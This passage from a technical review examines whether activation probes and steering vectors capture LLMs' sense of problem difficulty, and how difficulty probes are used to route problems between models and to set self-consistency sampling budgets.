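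The pushes may also have differed greatly in size. Neither paper compares its added vector with the size of the activations, and a standard deviation along a decoder can be a small distance. In the two-entry example, if the variance of topic is 9, the standard deviation is 3.2 along the difference in means, (1, 0), but only 0.7 along the decoder, because the decoder cancels the large variation due to topic. A push of three standard deviations would then be less than a quarter as long along the decoder as along the difference in means. Gjølbye and colleagues also averaged activations over repeated attempts before fitting, which reduces the standard deviation further.

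Weak steering has little effect even in the experiments of Sheng and colleagues. On code generation, strengths of −0.05 and 0.05 changed the average length for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by less than 3%, although they steered every layer. The length fell by 29% at −0.15 and by 79% at −0.2. An experiment that steered too weakly to reach that range would appear to show no effect.

Steering a single layer can be enough if the change is large. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* rotated the activation at the last prompt token once, at one layer, towards a direction computed separately for each question. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy without written reasoning from 46% to 85%. Rotating a quarter of the way raised it only to 54%. Building these directions required the correct answers, so the directions may simply encode those answers. Using one averaged direction per task left accuracy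 at 46%, so a shared direction can fail even when question-specific directions work.

Which tokens are steered could matter as much as which layer. Gjølbye and colleagues left the prompt's activations unchanged, and a model can access those through attention while it reasons. If its estimate of difficulty is stored there, the original estimate was still available during steering.

Their direction may also be imprecise. It comes from 500 problems, and the probe explained only about a fifth of the variation in difficulty that length did not account for. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, weights fitted to different parts of the same data had typical cosines as low as 0.82, compared with 0.99 for differences in means, even though those probes had many more training examples than this one. A noisy weight vector is partly random, so steering with it should have an effect closer to that of the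 random control.

The difference in subject does not explain the disagreement well. Sheng and colleagues built their vector from mathematics problems, yet it changed how long the same 7-billion-parameter model reasoned about programming. On code generation, the average rose from 1,905 tokens with the strongest push towards "easy" to 10,233 with the strongest push towards "hard". On code execution, it rose from 281 to 4,688. The difference in labels is also unlikely to matter much, because models tend to reason for longer on problems that are hard on either scale.

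### Directions tied to ending the reasoning

Disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the code-execution results of Sheng and colleagues. In all five models, reasoning grew longer at every step from α = −0.2 to α = 0.2. If random vectors had a steady effect on length, each would be as likely to shorten the reasoning as to lengthen it. The chance of all five models changing in the predicted direction would then be 1 in 32.

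The vector therefore probably affects length in a specific way, but it may not change any estimate of difficulty. Sheng and colleagues report that their length probe gives mostly positive readings for the vector, which they take as further evidence of planning. Adding a vector r to an activation changes the probe's reading by w·r, regardless of the probe's constant b. But their formula includes b, so a large positive b could make the readings positive even if w·r were zero.

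*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* controlled solution length with a direction constructed to exclude problem difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B solved arithmetic word problems in numbered steps. The direction is the average difference, over many problems, between the activation just before the final answer and the activations just before each step of the same solution. Both sides of each difference come from the same problem, so its difficulty is the same on both. The direction points from "still working" to "about to answer".

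When they added or subtracted this vector at five layers, the effect on length grew fairly steadily up to a strength of 0.8. Above that, the model often fell into loops. Fewer than 1% of outputs looped at strengths below 0.5.

Sheng's difference in means may contain some of this finishing direction. Removing that part and steering with the rest would show whether anything specific to difficulty affects length.

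### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Steering results also vary a good deal in other areas. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering can depend on the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Conflicting results on difficulty are therefore not unusual, even between experiments with similar methods.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for features of the training data that predict how reliably steering works. He used difference-in-means vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the two classes were well separated along the vector. He concluded that steering fails when a single direction poorly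 approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Sheng and colleagues found cosines of about 0.99 between their vectors for different MATH levels, but those vectors are averages, and Braun's measure concerns individual examples. Suppose each difference between a hard and an easy problem is a shared vector of length 1 plus an unrelated vector of length 5. A single difference then has a cosine of 0.20 with the shared vector, while two averages, each over 1,000 such differences, have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. This gap may be especially large for difficulty, because a hard problem and an easy one usually differ in many other ways.

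Two vectors that are almost parallel can also differ in their effects. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) examined directions along which tiny pushes cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions made up 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition. Removing them made the model's response much less erratic, although the remaining vector had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original.

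### What a decisive experiment would need

To test the competing explanations, researchers should compare steering vectors within one model, on the same held-out problems and with a token limit that few answers reach. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the natural choice because both teams used it. The vectors would be the difference in means, the ridge weights and the pattern Σw, each computed with and without removing length. All of them should have the same size, stated as a share of the average activation, as in *The Confidence Manifold*, which used 5% as its unit.

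Ordinary random vectors may be too weak a control. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a push along the others may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control is to shuffle the difficulty labels among problems on the same topic, recompute the difference in means, and scale it to the size of the real vector. If the labels made no difference, the real vector would have a 1 in 100 chance of changing reasoning length more than all of 99 shuffled ones.

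The researchers should also steer the prompt and the reasoning separately. If steering the prompt lengthened the reasoning, and steering with the same vector during reasoning had little effect, planning would be the better explanation. The opposite result would suggest that the vector affects the decision to stop. In both cases, they should repeat the test after removing the finishing direction, and fit a new probe at a later layer to check that steering changed the difficulty reading.

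They would also need to report accuracy, count looping and cut-off answers separately, and choose the steering strength on problems not used for the final score. They could also delete the difficulty directions while the model runs, which Gjølbye and colleagues did only on recorded activations. If this removed the model's tendency to reason longer on harder problems, and deleting the same number of control directions did not, that would be strong evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

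## Using a probe to choose a model or a sampling budget

A probe can save computation even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. An operator only needs to predict, before any answer is generated, which problems a cheap model will fail or which are worth several attempts. The conflicting steering results therefore don't matter for this use.

### The routing rule

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means choosing a model separately for each problem. They had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning. For each problem, the rule picks the option with the highest value of

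p̂ − λĉ

Here p̂ is the predicted chance that a majority vote over five attempts will be correct, ĉ is the option's average cost on the training problems (scaled between 0 and 1), and λ is the weight on cost.

Suppose a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. On problem A, the probes predict a success probability of 0.90 for the cheap model and 0.95 for the expensive one. On problem B, they predict 0.30 and 0.80.

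| Problem and λ | Cheap model | Expensive model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, λ = 0.2 | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | Cheap |
| B, λ = 0.2 | 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | Expensive |
| A, λ = 0.6 | 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 | Cheap |
| B, λ = 0.6 | 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | Cheap |

The expensive model is chosen only if it raises the predicted chance of success by more than λ times the difference in cost. This threshold is 0.18 for the smaller λ and 0.54 for the larger one.

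Each option, including each reasoning level of GPT-OSS, needs its own probe, and each probe needs labelled attempts. For MATH, this required five answers from every option to each of 7,500 training and validation problems. If these problems cost as much each as the test problems, the labels cost about $116. The savings reported below would cover that after about 21,000 problems.

### Results on MATH, AIME and GSM8K

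The table shows results for the 5,000 MATH test problems, with costs based on the prices of Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for customers. The IRT router estimates each problem's difficulty and each model's ability from text embeddings. The router with perfect knowledge uses advance information about which options will be correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
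| Always GPT-OSS, low | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Always R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| Always GPT-OSS, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| IRT router | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Probe router, λ = 1 | 89.2% | $5.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.44 |

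With λ = 0.1, the probe router matches the accuracy of always using high reasoning at 69% lower cost, which Lugoloobi and colleagues round to 70%. But always using medium reasoning would save about as much and lose only 0.6 points of accuracy. The router is 0.7 points more accurate than medium reasoning and costs 7% more.

The probes are more useful at the two ends of the range. With λ = 0, the router is more accurate than any single option and costs 35% less than high reasoning. With λ = 1, it reaches 89.2% for $5.56. Choosing randomly between low and medium reasoning, in the proportion that gives the same accuracy, would cost about $8.20.

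No real router can match perfect knowledge, because that router also knows which majority votes will be right by luck.

The main results leave out the cost of running every model over the prompt, but an appendix adds it, and the probe rows in the table include it. The cost is small: if prompts average 150 tokens, reading all 5,000 with all five options costs about 46 cents. This figure doesn't include the expense of keeping several models loaded.

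Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the router matched the 93.3% accuracy of high reasoning on AIME 2025 at a 37% lower cost, though their dollar figures ($1.15 and $1.75) give 34%. In the appendix run, the router sent 16 of the 30 problems to high reasoning, 13 to medium and one to the R1 model. High reasoning solves only three problems that medium reasoning fails. A router that sent 16 random problems to high reasoning and the rest to medium would have a 14% chance of sending all three to high reasoning. The researchers tried many values of λ and don't describe using a separate set of problems to choose one. At λ = 0.27, the router was no more accurate than medium reasoning alone and cost slightly more.

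Routing can improve little on GSM8K, because four of the five options solve at least 90% of the problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues write that the router identifies Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the best value, but it sent fewer than half of the problems there and most of the others to low reasoning. At λ = 0.53, it solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.47, compared with $2.14 for high reasoning. Always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives the same accuracy for $0.43.

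### Comparable probabilities and realistic costs

A probe can rank problems well and still be a poor basis for routing. The routing rule compares predictions for different models, so if one probe's predictions are all 0.2 too high, the rule sends too many problems to that probe's model. This error doesn't change the probe's AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, found a problem of this kind when they routed MATH problems in ten languages. With probes trained only on English, the router solved at most 80.8% of the problems. Rescaling the predictions raised this to 85.0% without changing any probe's ranking. Training on the same number of problems spread over all ten languages gave 86.6%. This cost 13% less than always using GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning,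 which solved 85.9%. Of these two differences, only the saving is larger than the random error. These figures are more reliable than the AIME result because Paganelli and colleagues chose λ on separate problems.

Lugoloobi and colleagues give each option one average cost, although a reasoning model may write many times more on one problem than on another. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) added probes that predict how much each model will write. On eight of nine datasets, this cut costs by 9% to 33% at the same accuracy, compared with a router that assumed each model's median length. Knowing the exact lengths would have cut costs by 29% to 61%.

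They also compared their router with a random mix of models, a comparison missing from the MATH results above. At equal accuracy, the router cost 15% to 47% less on six datasets and about the same on the other three. When it used median lengths instead of predicted ones, it no longer beat the random mix on AIME or on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Routing also did little to raise peak accuracy. On seven datasets, the router's most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model.

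### Predicting the success of closed models

A probe needs a model's activations, which usually means having its weights. But the activations can come from a different model than the one that answers the question. *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, used open-weight models to read each question and trained small neural networks on their activations to predict which other models would answer it correctly, including closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers still needed graded answers from every model.

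For a pool of 11 large models, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best method based on text embeddings. The router was right on 76.3% of the questions, compared with 65.4% for the best single model, and cost 74% less than the most expensive model. Reading the questions added less than 1% to the router's cost. In a newer pool that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the accuracy gain was only 1.2 points, partly because every model was right on more than half of the questions.

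Varshney and colleagues also found that large Qwen models' activations often predicted another model's success better than that model's own activations did. This is close to a direct test of whether success probes read a model's internal self-assessment, and the result is evidence against that claim. A success probe must get much of its signal from information about the question that any capable model computes, combined with what the probe learns about the target model from the labels.

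For some questions, a probe can't reliably predict success from the prompt alone. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make their own correctness easier to read from their activations. On medical exam questions, the probe for a 4-billion-parameter model predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after it. Routing among four model sizes with only the early probe gave 77.3% accuracy and took 10.1 seconds per question. Adding a check after each answer, and moving to a larger model if the check failed, raised accuracy to 81.8% and the time to 11.6 seconds.

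As reported earlier, probes on GSM8K and AMC also became less accurate when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. This matters less for routing when the expensive model solves nearly every problem, because its predicted chance of success then hardly varies and the choice depends mainly on the cheap model's probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried a rule that uses only that probe, sending a problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to GPT-OSS at medium reasoning whenever Qwen's predicted chance of success fell below 0.6. The rule matched the accuracy of always using GPT-OSS at medium reasoning, at 17% lower cost.

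### Activation-informed self-consistency

Operators can also keep one model and vary the number of answers it generates. Self-consistency takes a majority vote over many answers, which uses a lot of compute when every problem gets the same number. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* introduces activation-informed self-consistency, which uses a difficulty probe to set the number for each problem.

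The probe reads neurons in the model's feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. The researchers compared each neuron's average activation at the last token on easier and harder MATH problems. They kept the neurons that differed and fitted a logistic probe to separate level 1 problems from level 5 problems. They call the chosen set highly sparse but don't say how many neurons it contains. The selection rule printed in the paper keeps any neuron that is more active on average on the easier problems, which would be true of about half of all neurons by chance.

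In a new dataset, a problem counts as hard if its predicted probability of being hard is above a cut-off, which is the average for the dataset. The model answers an easy problem once. For a hard one, it writes five answers and then adds more until one answer has more than half of the votes, up to a limit of 40. Because the cut-off is relative to the dataset, some problems in an Olympiad-level set will count as easy even if all of them are hard for the model.

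The table compares the method with a fixed 40 answers.

| Model and test | Average number of answers | Accuracy with 40 answers | Accuracy with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 9.7 | 61.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 6.7 | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, MATH500 | 5.2 | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 26.2 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 8.7 | 36.7% | 38.5% |

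On MATH500, the method needs 76% to 87% fewer answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, it needs 83% fewer answers but only 73% fewer tokens. On the two AIME tests, it needs 25% to 55% fewer answers across the three models, and each model's accuracy on each test changes by at most one problem out of 30.

The gains of two to three points on MATH500 are suspicious, because taking fewer votes should not normally raise accuracy. Accuracy from a single run on 500 problems is always a multiple of 0.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's score of 66.71% with 40 answers must therefore be an average over several runs, while its 69.60% with fewer votes could come from one run.

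The probe may account for only part of the savings. A method without a probe, which stops sampling when agreement exceeds 95%, already reduces the average for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 to 11.3 answers. Activation-informed self-consistency stops at 50%. The paper doesn't report results for the method without a probe at the 50% threshold, which would show how much the probe adds.

More votes can also lower accuracy on a hard problem. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier evidence that extra votes help on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is then right 32% of the time with five answers and about 10% with 41. If the model instead gives the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over 41 answers is right about 90% of the time. Extra answers therefore help most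 when the correct answer is only slightly more common than the next most common one, and a label of "hard" doesn't identify those problems.

Agreement between the first answers is a more direct guide. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) draws a few answers to each question, without using a probe, and divides the rest of the budget among the questions where they disagree. For example, with a budget of 16 answers for four questions, the method might first draw two answers to each. If the answers to two of the questions disagree, those questions get four more answers each and the others get none. This method still wastes votes if the model favours a wrong answer, and it needs at least two answers to every question.

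### The value-function method

*The LLM Already Knows* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the expected quality of an answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. It uses reinforcement learning's value function, which gives the expected reward from a given point onwards. The estimator, F, is a two-layer neural network that takes the last layer's activation as input.

A linear success probe learns from one activation per problem, labelled with the final result. Zhu and colleagues instead have the model write full responses, and train F on the activation at every token. At each step, training reduces the square of

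γF(next activation) − F(current activation)

and at the last token the actual reward replaces the next estimate. The discount factor γ is at most 1. Suppose γ is 1 and F gives 0.5 at the end of the prompt and 0.7 one token later. Training then moves the first estimate up towards 0.7. Over many responses, information about the final results passes back, token by token, to the prompt.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the discount factor γ is 1, the ideal value estimate at the prompt is the model's success rate. A linear probe fitted to success rates predicts the same quantity. If γ is less than 1, the estimate also falls as the response gets longer. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away has a discounted value of about 0.37.

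Zhu and colleagues counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly all three times. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, two sets of questions with images, but only 0.67 on GSM8K. The linear probe of Lugoloobi and colleagues reached 0.78 on GSM8K, though with a related Qwen model and a different label. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with prompting, agreement between answers and fine-tuned models, but not with a linear probe on the same activations, so it is unknown whether the more complex training helps. An estimator trained on a Qwen model was no better than chance on a Llama model, so this method also needs separate training for each model.

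They used the estimates to give easy questions one direct answer and hard ones a longer method, such as a vote over ten reasoned answers. With that vote, if 60% of questions were easy, the average number of answers per question would fall from 10 to 4.6. The method was the most accurate of those they compared, with fewer or similar numbers of tokens. They charted the token counts but did not state a percentage saved. Asking the model to judge difficulty often used even fewer tokens, but the model labelled most questions easy, which lowered accuracy.

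### Matching the label to the use

The right label for routing is each model's own success rate under the settings it will run with. A human difficulty rating is the same for every model, so it doesn't capture that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does better on GSM8K than GPT-OSS at medium reasoning, which costs almost twice as much.

The best label for setting a sampling budget would be the accuracy that extra votes add, which researchers can calculate from repeated attempts. Activation-informed self-consistency instead uses MATH difficulty levels, which are easier to get because the dataset already includes them but only approximate the added accuracy.

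Human ratings are the right label for sorting problems for people, for example when a teacher orders new exercises by difficulty. A model's success rate would be misleading because a strong model solves nearly all school problems, so most would tie. The ratings should come from students similar to those who will use the exercises.
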